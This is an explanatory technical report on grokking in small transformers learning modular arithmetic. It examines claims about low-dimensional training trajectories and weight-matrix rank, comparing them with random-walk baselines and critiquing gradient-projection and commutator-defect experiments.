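# Low-rank structure in training trajectories and weight matrices during grokking

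## What is grokking, and what can "low-rank" mean here?

Grokking occurs when a neural network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The network first learns to answer every training example correctly but does little better than guessing on examples it has never seen. With further training, its accuracy on unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using small networks that learned tables of arithmetic.

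A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights. The networks in these experiments have a few hundred thousand of them, mostly arranged in matrices, and training adjusts them a little at each step. Two claims from 2026 about how the weights change concern different objects, although they sound opposed. Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, reports that the path of a grokking network through the space of all its parameters keeps close to a few directions, while its individual weight matrices stay effectively full-rank. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, find that weight matrices lose rank as a network groks. Rank also has several definitions in this work. Yongzhong Xu is the sole author of many of the preprints on training paths, so much of the evidence about paths rests on one researcher's code and choices.

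### Modular addition

The standard task is addition modulo 97, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13. With both numbers running from 0 to 96, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. The experimenter trains the network on a randomly chosen fraction of them and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 13 comes after 12. The network has to infer anything it learns about the order of the numbers from how they combine.

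Mehendale and Chopra trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind current language models) on 30% of the pairs. Every run fitted its training data within 250 steps. They define the onset of grokking as the first step with test accuracy of at least 95%. In the 29 runs that grokked, which differed only in their random seed, onset came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a two-layer model on half the pairs, and its test accuracy on addition passed a lower threshold of 90% at about step 2,900.

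The delay has no characteristic length and depends considerably on the amount of data. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the delay vanishes, and accuracy on the training and held-out examples rises together.

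The other main influence is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each training step. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, it multiplies the weights by 0.999 per step, so a weight changed only by decay would shrink to about 2% of its starting size after 4,000 steps. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data their networks needed, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, describe how the outcome changes as decay gets stronger. With too little, the network only memorises. A moderate amount produces delayed generalisation, a larger amount makes training and test loss fall together, and too much prevents the network from learning anything.

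Grokking does not require weight decay. The best-known grokking curve, from Power and colleagues, comes from a network trained without it on division modulo 97. The network fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the test pairs. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network, without attention layers and with a squared-error loss, that grokked at around step 12,700 with or without weight decay. Still, most of the transformers discussed here train with weight decay, and it can change both kinds of rank even without learning.

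### What the network learns

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does addition modulo 113 once it has grokked. It places the numbers on a circle and adds by rotating. Write P for the modulus and choose a whole number k. Let w = 2πk/P, and represent the number a by the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is a point on a circle. As a runs from 0 to P − 1 the point goes round k times, and k is the frequency. To add two numbers the network combines their points with a schoolbook identity:

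cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its companion for the sine. The remainder needs no separate step, because going once round the circle returns to the same place. For each candidate answer c the network then computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the best wrong one. Modulo 97, the scores would be 1 and cos(2π/97), or about 0.998. Each frequency has different near misses, so adding the waves for several frequencies keeps the right answer's score highest and lets the near misses cancel. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five key frequencies out of a possible 56. Deleting those five reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others improved it slightly. Pearce and colleagues found the same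 algorithm in a network without attention trained modulo 67, with frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. Other runs used other frequencies.

This algorithm forms well before test performance improves. Nanda and colleagues divide their main run into memorisation (up to step 1,400), formation of the circular algorithm (up to step 9,400) and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what remains of the memorised answers (up to step 14,000). Test performance jumps only during the cleanup. Their explanation is that the circular algorithm produces the same answers as the memorised table with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Each frequency needs only a handful of directions in a weight matrix, so a network that uses few frequencies might need only low-rank matrices.

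### The rank of one matrix

A weight matrix W turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition splits this action into independent channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Channel i takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. By convention, the singular values are nonnegative and ordered from largest to smallest. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values. Truncating W to rank k keeps only the first k terms, and no other rank-k matrix is closer to W in the sum of squared differences between entries.

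Exact rank is nearly useless for trained networks. Random noise keeps every singular value from being exactly zero, so almost any trained matrix has full rank, even if the network uses only three of its channels. Researchers therefore use approximate measures of rank, four of which matter here.

Effective rank is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy and pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. If the nonzero values are unequal, it is less than the number of nonzero values. Effective rank seldom reaches its maximum. Mehendale and Chopra measured 114.6 out of a possible 128 for the random initial matrix in their simpler network, so any fall during training has to be measured from 114.6 rather than 128.

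The energy rank is the number of leading directions needed to reach a stated share, such as 90% or 99%, of the sum of the squared singular values. This sum equals the matrix's squared norm (the sum of its squared entries). Squaring gives more weight to the large values, so the small ones count for less than in the effective rank. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix (2021)* lists further variants, which agree when the nonzero singular values are equal and otherwise differ in how much weight they give to the small ones.

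Neither measure takes the task into account. To do so, Mehendale and Chopra replace a matrix with its rank-k truncation, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure the test accuracy and the outputs. The accuracy rank is the smallest k that keeps 99% of the test accuracy. The output rank is the smallest k for which the norm of the change in the network's outputs, taken over all test inputs, is within 10% of the norm of the original outputs.

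Each of these has a different value in a toy network small enough to work out by hand. The network multiplies five inputs, each either +1 or −1, by 11, 5, 2, 1 and 1, and adds the products. Its task is to determine whether the first input is +1, and it outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The weight matrix has the five multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the multipliers are also its singular values. The test set is all 32 possible inputs.

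| Measure | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | five nonzero singular values | 5 |
| Effective rank | shares 0.55, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05; entropy 1.205 | 3.3 |
| Energy rank (90%) | squares 121, 25, 4, 1, 1, total 152; the first holds 80%, the first two 96% | 2 |
| Accuracy rank | 11 is more than 5 + 2 + 1 + 1, so the first direction settles every answer | 1 |
| Output rank | error √(2/152) = 11.5% with three directions, √(1/152) = 8.1% with four | 4 |

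This matrix has an accuracy rank of one but a nearly full output rank. The two differ because of the margin, the distance between the correct output and the highest wrong one. When the margin is large, answers stay the same even after a crude truncation. Margins can keep growing after a network has grokked, so the accuracy rank can drop even though the outputs depend on as many directions as before. Mehendale and Chopra added the output rank for this reason.

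In the toy network, the output rank equals the 99% energy rank because the inputs spread evenly over all directions and no nonlinearity follows the matrix. Real networks satisfy neither condition, and their later layers can amplify a direction that carries almost no energy. An energy rank is therefore at best a rough guide to how much of a matrix can be removed without harming the network's performance.

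The measured rank also depends on which matrix is analysed. Xu computes energy ranks for the weight change ΔW, the trained matrix minus its random starting value, whereas Mehendale and Chopra analyse the trained matrix itself. If weight decay has erased the starting weights from the trained matrix, ΔW still contains them with a minus sign, so a low-rank trained matrix can have a full-rank ΔW.

### The rank of a training path

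The second kind of rank is that of the trajectory matrix, which the network itself never uses. This matrix has one row for each checkpoint saved during training and one column for each parameter. Each row is a displacement, calculated by subtracting the parameters at initialisation from the parameters at that checkpoint. The displacement shows how far, and in which direction, the network has moved from its starting point.

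Singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the trajectory components. Each component is a direction in the space of all the parameters analysed, and the checkpoints spread most along the first. A component's share of the spread is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. A first-component share near 100% means that training moved the network back or forth along an almost straight line.

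Xu's papers apply this at two scales. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* analyses each attention matrix separately. It takes a snapshot every 100 steps and flattens each one into a row, which has 16,384 numbers for a 128 × 128 matrix. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* flattens the whole network, which has between 315,427 and about 2.2 million parameters.

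The two papers also differ in whether they centre the matrix. The first subtracts each column's mean over the checkpoints, as textbook principal component analysis does. The second describes subtracting only the initial parameters. This choice can greatly change the first component's share. For example, if a network has two parameters whose displacements at four checkpoints are (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0), the uncentred squares sum to 402 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so the share is 99.5%. Centring subtracts the mean, (10, 0), which leaves a sum of 2 along each axis and a share of 50%. Only the centred figure is strictly a share of variance. It describes how the network moved between checkpoints, whereas the uncentred figure mostly reflects how far the network ended up from where it began.

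Checkpoint spacing also matters, because phases of training with more checkpoints get more weight. A trajectory matrix cannot have more components than rows, so a run with 100 checkpoints occupies at most 100 of several hundred thousand dimensions, whatever the network learned. The measured dimensions therefore need to be compared with chance.

### Why one rank does not determine the other

Suppose that training moves a square weight matrix in a straight line:

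W(t) = W(0) + tR

where R is a fixed random matrix of full rank. Every row of the trajectory matrix is then a multiple of the same flattened R. The path has exactly one dimension and the first-component share is 100%, centred or not. Yet the weight change at any step is tR, which has the full rank of R. A 128 × 128 matrix can in this way change along all 128 of its singular directions while its path stays on a line.

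Weight decay alone would produce a one-dimensional trajectory with full-rank weight changes, even in a network that learned nothing. If nothing else acted on the weights of Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, a matrix would follow W(t) = 0.999ᵗ W(0) and shrink straight towards zero. The displacement at every step would be a negative multiple of W(0), which is a random matrix of full rank.

Conversely, a trajectory can span many dimensions even when every weight change has rank one. Let the weight change at checkpoint t be a matrix with a 1 in the t-th place on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so that training undoes each change as it makes the next. These changes are orthogonal in parameter space, so 128 checkpoints span 128 dimensions, and without centring each component accounts for less than 1% of the total. If the 1 could also appear off the diagonal, the trajectory of a 128 ×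 128 matrix could span all 16,384 dimensions while every weight change still had rank one.

Each component of a trajectory is a long row of numbers, and the part that belongs to one weight matrix can be reshaped into a matrix with its own rank. If an uncentred path has exactly k components, and each reshapes into a matrix of rank at most r, then the change in that weight matrix has rank at most k × r. A path with few components therefore guarantees a low-rank change only if r is also small. Xu presents as a puzzle how a process confined to a low-dimensional path can produce full-rank matrices that resist compression. This is algebraically possible when r is large, but the size of r in a network that groks has to be measured.

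## How few directions does a grokking trajectory occupy, and how few would chance produce?

In Xu's measurements, most of a grokking network's training path lies along a handful of directions, and often along just one. Random walks are also concentrated in a few directions. In a long random walk through a space of very many dimensions, a single direction holds about 61% of the variance, or about 81% of the squared length without centring. Most of the paths Xu measured are moderately more concentrated in one direction than that, but the paths of networks that never grok can also be more concentrated than a random walk.

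### The measured paths

In the single-task study, Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 parameters, each on one operation modulo 97. With weight decay, the models grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², but not a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Xu analysed each attention matrix separately, with centring, and found a first-component share of 68–83%. The paper is inconsistent about what this range covers. The abstract reports it for 36 conditions, half of them without weight decay, while the results section reports it for the runs that grokked. A later passage gives the single-task share as 70–94%.

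These paths contain few points because Xu stopped each run soon after it generalised. A network that learned addition by step 2,900, for example, produced only about 30 snapshots. The share rose as the analysis covered more of the run, so the paths became straighter overall as training went on. The share was lower in a much slower set-up with a lower learning rate, a tenth of the weight decay and three layers instead of two.

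An earlier study, Xu's *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026), counted components instead of reporting the first component's share of the variance. Xu trained transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward layers to find the marked numbers in a sequence of 32 symbols and add them modulo 8 or 16. Three or four components held 90% of the variance in each attention matrix's path. This count was stable across random seeds, although the directions differed from run to run. Preliminary runs on multiplication needed four to six components. When Xu added the usual feed-forward layers, the paths no longer collapsed clearly onto three or four dimensions. This limits how far the result applies to grokking transformers, since Xu's later models all have feed-forward layers.

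The highest shares come from networks that learned three tasks at once: addition, multiplication and x² + y², all modulo 97. The tasks share the transformer's body but have separate output layers. Xu trained three sizes of model at five strengths of weight decay, and all 15 combinations grokked. This time the analysis covered the whole network and did not centre the data. The first component accounted for 90–97% of the total, and the first three together for more than 96%.

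Xu then asked how many components it takes to rebuild a working network. Write θ₀ for the initial parameters, Δ for the final displacement and v₁, v₂ and so on for the trajectory components, each scaled to length one. The network rebuilt from k components has parameters

θₖ = θ₀ + (v₁·Δ)v₁ + (v₂·Δ)v₂ + … + (vₖ·Δ)vₖ

Each cell below gives the smallest k at which all three tasks reached 95% of the full network's accuracy, followed by the smallest k for 99%.

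| Parameters | Weight decay 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315,427 | 5 / 7 | 5 / 16 | 6 / 11 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 7 |
| 580,387 | 5 / 15 | 5 / 7 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
| 2,209,059 | 4 / over 30 | 3 / 6 | 3 / over 30 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 |

Two to six components were enough to reach the 95% threshold. The largest model needed the fewest, but it also grokked soonest. At a weight decay of 1.0, it had learned all three tasks by step 6,400, while the smallest model took until about step 25,000, so the largest model's path may have had less time to change direction.

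To reach the 99% threshold, two of the large models needed more than 30 components, mostly because of x² + y². Accuracy on that task levelled off at about 97% of its full value, then rose slowly as Xu added many small components. Addition and multiplication needed only three to five components.

These reconstructions also had an advantage, because Xu left the number embeddings and the output layers at their final trained values and rebuilt only the body of the transformer. In the smallest model, the parts left in place contain 49,955 of the 315,427 parameters, or 16%.

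Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, applied a reconstruction formula to every parameter and set the threshold at 90% test accuracy on every task. The study covered two-task and three-task models, with three random seeds at each strength of weight decay. Averaged over seeds, the three-task models needed 4.3 to 6.3 components and the two-task models 5.0 to 8.3, which Xu summarises as 4–8. Individual runs needed between 3 and 10. Xu chose not to centre the data because centring suppresses the main direction of drift, but reports that centring gives similar counts.

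One three-task run at a weight decay of 1.0 shows how accuracy depends on the number of components:

| Components | Share of path | Addition | Multiplication | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 20.4% | 36.7% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 74.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

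With one component, this network already answers almost half of the x² + y² questions correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing, and at weaker weight decay it answers 59% correctly. Adding the second component lowers accuracy, and so does adding the fourth. These results do not support Xu's statements that the first component has no capacity to generalise and that accuracy jumps from chance to nearly perfect at a critical number of components. With three components, the network scores between 74% and 95% on questions it never saw in training, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's broader interpretation that the leading components record memorisation while the generalising solution sits in the small remainder.

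### What a random walk produces

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what principal component analysis gives for a path whose steps are all random (*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, 2018). They started from the common practice of plotting a network's training path along its first two components, which usually hold most of the variance.

In a random walk of n steps that starts at zero, each step is independent, has no preferred direction, and has an average squared length of 1. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost perpendicular. The positions after s and t steps then overlap only through the steps they share, so their dot product is close to the smaller of s and t. These dot products form an n × n matrix whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the trajectory matrix, and these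 eigenvalues determine each component's share of the total.

That matrix doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the exact distribution of the steps. A long random walk therefore has the same shares in 16,384 dimensions as in two million, as long as the noise covers many more directions than there are steps. The shares are concentrated because a step taken early in the walk remains part of every later position, so most of the positions resemble one another even though no two steps do.

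With centring, the eigenvectors are cosine waves that complete k half-periods over the walk. For a long walk the k-th eigenvalue approaches n²/(π²k²), and the eigenvalues add up to n²/6. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of component k:

6 / (π²k²)

In a long random walk, the first component holds 61% of the variance and the first two hold 76%. Six components are enough for 90%, and 66 hold about 99%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein put about 95% in the first 12. They found that the formula closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and is common in neural network training, does not change these shares in the limit of a long walk.

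Their paper covers only the centred case, but the same matrix of dot products also gives the uncentred one. Its eigenvectors are sine waves that start from zero, as the walk does, and complete an odd number of quarter-periods. The k-th eigenvalue approaches 4n²/(π²(2k − 1)²). The eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is 1 + 2 + … + n, or about n²/2 for a long walk. The share of component k is therefore

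8 / (π²(2k − 1)²)

This gives 81% for the first component, 90% for the first two, 93% for the first three and 96% for the first five. These uncentred percentages were calculated for this report, not taken from published results. Centring reduces the walk's total squared length by two-thirds, from n²/2 to n²/6, and most of what it removes lies along one direction, so the same walk looks much straighter without centring.

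Both formulas remain accurate for short paths. With 30 snapshots, about as many as Xu's runs on addition contain, the centred share of the first component is still 61%.

### How far the measured paths exceed chance

A fair comparison uses the centred baseline for centred measurements and the uncentred baseline for the others.

| Measurement | Measured | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task, attention matrices, centred: first component | 68–83% | 61% |
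| Attention-only models, centred: components for 90% of variance | 3–4 | 6 |
| Three-task, whole network, uncentred: first component | 90–97% | 81% |
| Three-task, whole network, uncentred: first three components | over 96% | 93% |

Much of the wide gap between the single-task and three-task figures comes from centring. A random walk's figure would also be 20 points higher without centring.

A centred random walk leaves 39% of its variance outside the first component, and Xu's single-task paths leave 17–32%. An uncentred walk leaves 19% of its squared length outside, and the three-task whole-network paths leave 3–10%. The three-task paths are therefore considerably straighter than a random walk, while the least concentrated single-task paths are only a little straighter.

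The results for the same three-task models differ considerably when the analysis covers only their attention matrices. At a weight decay of 1.0, Xu reports first-component shares of 49–65% for three tasks and 55–77% for two. Xu states that the analysis is uncentred throughout. If so, all these shares are below the random walk's 81%. But it seems more likely that Xu centred the attention matrices, because Xu compares these shares directly with those from the single-task study. Even with centring, the three-task shares range from below the chance value of 61% to slightly above it.

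Xu tested the single-task shares against a random-walk null model and found them 5–20 standard deviations higher. Xu concludes that the concentration is not an artefact of the path's smoothness. That conclusion is right, but the number of standard deviations is a poor guide to the size of the effect. If 10,000 coin tosses land heads 52% of the time, the result is four standard deviations from fair, even though the coin is nearly fair. Many dimensions make a small departure from a random walk easy to detect, as many tosses do for a small bias in a coin.

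In a random walk through 16,384 dimensions, the number of entries in one attention matrix, each coordinate moves independently. The first-component share averages over all the coordinates, so it varies little between walks. By a rough calculation, its standard deviation would be only 0.3 percentage points. A path with a share of about 62% would therefore lie five standard deviations above the average, even though it would be only slightly straighter than a walk with 61%.

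The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so the test result also depends on the dimension of the null walks, which the paper does not give. In 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 1.2 percentage points, and shares of 68–83% would lie roughly 6 to 19 standard deviations above the mean, close to what Xu reports. In 16,384 dimensions, the same shares would lie about 25 to 77 standard deviations above the mean. The difference in percentage points, 7 to 22, is the same in both cases, so it describes the effect better.

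A random walk is also easy to reject, because the trajectory only needs some consistent direction of movement. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if every step includes the same small push, the first component of a long walk lies along the direction of the push, and the other components behave as before. Over 30 snapshots, even a push one-fifth as long as the random part of each step would raise the centred share from 61% to about 75%, near the middle of Xu's single-task range. Any optimiser that steadily reduces a loss might supply such a push, and so would weight decay as it shrinks the initial weights.

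Ordinary training shows the same pattern, so an excess in the first component is not a distinctive sign of grokking. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed the path of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, over 150,000 training steps. The variances of the path's components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially towards the end of training. They describe the result as a random walk with a large drift.

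Xu's runs without weight decay also support this. In the single-task study, Xu describes their first-component shares as "moderately high". The random-walk test shows that the paths of grokking networks are not random, but it does not compare them with those of networks that only memorised. The three-task study includes that comparison for one random seed, and the networks without weight decay had the straighter paths. Their attention matrices had first-component shares of about 70–80%, against 50–55% for the networks that grokked. Xu suggests that memorising follows a simpler path and that generalising on all three tasks forces the network into more dimensions.

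Weight decay offers another possible explanation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a random walk with a pull towards a central point, which resembles the effect of weight decay on noisy weights. If the pull shrinks the walk's position by a fraction α at each step, then after about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps the walk stops moving outwards and wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre, and its variance spreads over more components. At a weight decay of 1.0 and Xu's learning rate of 0.001, α is 0.001, so this change would set in after about 500 steps. The three-task networks trained for well over 10,000 steps, so a random walk with no pull may be the wrong baseline for them. A better baseline would account for weight decay both shrinking the initial weights, which makes the path straighter, and confining the noise, which makes it less straight.

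### What rebuilding a network from a few components shows

Restoring a network's accuracy with a few components seems like stronger evidence than the share of variance they explain, because accuracy reflects the network's behavior. Xu concludes that learning follows a low-dimensional control signal, and compares the components to a building's blueprint.

The problem is that the final network is one of the checkpoints used to compute the components, so all the components together reconstruct it exactly. A single direction is also enough if it points from the initial parameters to the final ones, because moving the full distance along it reproduces every weight. This holds for any path, including that of a network that only memorised its training data or one whose weights changed at random.

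The number of components measures whether the directions that best describe the whole path also point to its end. Suppose a network with two parameters starts at (0, 0) and ends at (10, 10). If it moves in a straight line, its path has one component, which points directly at the solution. If it instead moves along one axis and then the other, with checkpoints at (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 5) and (10, 10), the first uncentred component holds 90% of the total sum of squares but points 28 degrees above the horizontal axis, while the solution lies at 45 degrees. A reconstruction from that component alone misses the solution by 29% of the straight-line distance from start to finish, and an exact reconstruction needs both components. The two paths differ in straightness but end at the same weights, so the network computes the same function in both cases.

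A random walk's final displacement also lies mostly in the span of the walk's own leading components. By the same calculation as before, the first five uncentred components capture on average 96% of its squared length. The small counts in Xu's tables are therefore partly what any accumulating path would produce. The rest depends on how straight the training path was and how large an error can be before the network's answers change.

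That tolerance varies greatly with the direction of the error. When Xu multiplied the final displacement by 0.95 or 1.05, accuracy dropped to about 1%. Yet the five-component reconstruction of the three-task run above worked well while leaving out 0.7% of the path's squared length. If the final displacement is typical of the path, the omitted part is about 8% as long as the whole, a larger error than the 5% from rescaling. The number of components needed to reach an accuracy threshold therefore depends on both the shape of the path and the network's sensitivity to particular errors, and that number alone cannot separate the two.

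The same problem affects the experiment in which Xu left out one component at a time. Removing any one of the first three broke all three tasks, and Xu infers that these components carry mechanisms the tasks share. This is plausible for networks whose tasks share most of their weights. But removing the first component takes away most of what the network learned, so failure on every task would be expected anyway. The third holds roughly 1.5–3% of the path's squared length in the runs for which Xu gives figures. If the final displacement is typical here too, removing the third component creates an error 12–17% as long as the displacement, more than twice the error from the rescaling that reduced a network to chance. Showing that the components themselves matter would require subtracting equally long pieces in other directions and checking whether the three tasks still fail together.

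The number of components also doesn't show how much information they contain. Each component comes from training the network and has one number for every parameter it covers. Xu suggests that the initial weights plus three to five components and their coefficients are "a dramatically compact representation" of a network that has grokked, but only the coefficients are compact, at three to five numbers. For the smallest three-task model, five components over the whole network amount to about 1.58 million numbers, five times as many as the trained network has, so storing the final weights directly would take less space and lose nothing.

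A low component count is therefore evidence that training took a fairly direct route, but not that the final solution is simple. Evidence of a simple solution would have to come from directions chosen without using the trained network, because those directions could not already encode the solution.

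## Can a network grok if its training is confined to those directions?

A grokking network's path lies near a few directions, but the network may not be able to learn by moving only along them. Xu tested whether it can by restricting the gradient during training. No network grokked modular arithmetic with its gradient confined to 16 trajectory directions, but none grokked with 16 random directions either, and the details of the experiment make the failure hard to interpret.

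### Xu's projection experiment

The gradient has one number for each parameter and points in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, so an optimiser moves the parameters roughly the opposite way. In the single-task study, Xu first trained a network normally to obtain its trajectory components. The top two from each of the four attention matrices, in both layers, gave 16 directions. Xu then trained again and changed the gradient at every step after step 500, by which time the network had memorised its training data. If g∥ is the part of the gradient along the 16 directions and g⊥ is the rest, the optimiser received

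g∥ + (1 − s) g⊥

where s runs from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (only the 16 directions).

Partial suppression delayed grokking. At s = 0.75, onset came 600–800 steps (20–25%) later than usual. At s = 1, none of the 12 runs (four operations with three seeds each) grokked. Suppressing 16 random directions instead shifted onset by fewer than 50 steps at intermediate values of s, but again prevented grokking at s = 1.

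Xu's abstract presents these results as evidence that grokking requires the gradient component orthogonal to the trajectory directions, but later passages present them as evidence that it requires motion along those directions. The experiment can support only the first claim, because its formula leaves g∥ unchanged at every value of s. Testing the second would require the opposite intervention, (1 − s) g∥ + g⊥, which suppresses the gradient along the trajectory directions and keeps the rest.

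Even the first conclusion needs qualifying, because the 12 failures may come from withholding gradients from everything outside the attention matrices, whatever happened inside them. The 16 directions lie entirely in those matrices, which contain 131,072 of the network's roughly 290,000 parameters, or 45%. At s = 1, the other 55%, including the number embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the output layer, receive no gradient. Weight decay still acts on them, and at Xu's settings it would shrink them to about 9% of their size by step 2,900, when addition usually groks. The circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found relies on embeddings that place the numbers on circles, and embeddings that had not formed circles by step 500 could hardly form them afterwards.

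### How the optimiser changes the test

The results at partial strength depend on the optimiser, AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. If all of a parameter's gradients shrink to a quarter of their size, the divisor soon shrinks by the same factor, and the update hardly changes. At s = 0.75, the embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer should therefore train almost normally.

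The same reasoning explains why the random directions made so little difference. On average, 16 random directions out of 290,000 hold 0.006% of the gradient's squared length. Suppressing everything else at s = 0.75 therefore shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor, and AdamW cancels that shrinkage. The random runs would have grokked on time whether or not the trajectory directions were special, so they are a weak control. Random directions taken from the same attention matrices, or trajectory directions from a network that only memorised, would be a better control.

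In the attention matrices, the intervention changes the balance between directions. Dividing the modified gradient by 1 − s gives g⊥ + g∥/(1 − s), so at s = 0.75 AdamW responds roughly as if the gradient along the trajectory were four times as large. Overweighting these directions delays grokking, but the delay doesn't measure how much orthogonal motion grokking needs.

AdamW also prevents strict confinement at s = 1. Xu confined the gradient to the subspace, but the parameters could still leave it. Suppose a network has two parameters and the only allowed direction is (3, 1). The projected gradient is always a multiple of (3, 1), but on the first step AdamW divides each coordinate by its own size, so the parameters move along (1, 1), 27 degrees off the allowed line. Weight decay also pulls them off the line.

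### Smaller doses and other tasks

Xu repeated the experiment on networks that learn two or three tasks at once, with a weight decay of 1.0 and one random seed. The table gives the step at which test accuracy on addition reached 90%.

| Orthogonal gradient removed | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14,100 | 25,600 |
| 1% | 18,100 | 35,200 |
| 2% | 21,200 | 42,400 |
| 3% | 23,500 | 35,000 |
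| 5% | 37,000 | 35,400 |
| 7% | 42,600 | 56,000 |
| 10–25% | not within 50,000 | not within 60,000 |

Xu describes a sharp threshold near 10% removal, beyond which grokking fails. But at 7% the networks had already used most of their allowed steps, so at 10% they may have just needed more time. With 50% removed, the two-task network grokked again, at step 36,900. Xu suggests that removing this much pushes training onto another route to a solution.

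These results also conflict with a separate analysis, in which the two-task network with the same seed grokked at about step 23,700 with 25% removed. The table records a failure at that dose. Even without intervention, one three-task run learned addition at step 25,600 and another with the same seed and weight decay at step 30,500. The largest delays exceed this variation, but one run per dose is too few to locate a threshold.

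On two other tasks, networks grokked despite the projection. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained one network to translate short commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and another to track how deeply brackets are nested. With the projection, the command network grokked at about step 28,500, compared with 9,500–17,500 normally, and the bracket network at about 4,500, compared with 2,900. Because both networks eventually grokked, the orthogonal gradient was not necessary on these tasks, although Xu treats the delays as confirmation that it is necessary on every task. The runs also don't show that the trajectory directions are sufficient, because AdamW lets some orthogonal motion back in.

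### When the order of two steps matters

Xu's account of what happens in the orthogonal directions relies on the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. Start from parameters θ₀ and draw two batches of training examples, A and B. One gradient step on A followed by one on B leads to θ_AB, and the reverse order leads to θ_BA. The defect is

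D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

where η is the step size, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at θ₀, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

For example, suppose a network has one parameter, which starts at 2. The slope of the loss on batch A equals the parameter's current value, and the slope on batch B is always 1. With a step size of 0.1, training on A then B takes the parameter from 2 to 1.8 to 1.7, while training on B then A takes it from 2 to 1.9 to 1.71. The results differ by 0.01, so D = 0.01/(0.2 × 0.1) = 0.5.

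For small steps, the difference θ_AB − θ_BA is approximately

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe how the loss on each batch curves. Xu uses D as a proxy for curvature. It is zero where the loss has no curvature, but also where the two products are equal, as they are when the batches are identical. The gradients' size matters too. Each term in the difference contains one gradient, while the denominator contains two, so halving both gradients doubles D even if the curvature stays the same. Gradients tend to shrink once a network has memorised its training data, so a rising defect doesn't necessarily mean rising curvature.

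Xu dates the rise to the first step at which D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level. In all 12 grokking runs, this came 600–1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. However, D also rose for the two operations that never grokked, to 30–50 times its early level. Grokking runs eventually reached 500–2,000 times the early level, but the two groups overlapped early on, when a forecast would have been useful. Networks trained without weight decay on the operations that normally grok showed a comparable acceleration but did not generalise.

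The warning also comes very early when training is slow. At the lowest learning rate, networks grokked after about 136,000 steps on average, and the defect rose about 128,000 steps before that. A rise so far ahead marks an early stage of training and gives little idea of when the network will generalise.

### Are the commutators orthogonal to the trajectory?

Xu found that the vector θ_AB − θ_BA lies almost entirely outside the trajectory subspace. In all 36 conditions, the ratio of the outside component's length to the whole vector's length was about 1.000. Xu takes this to mean that curvature does not push the training path out of the subspace.

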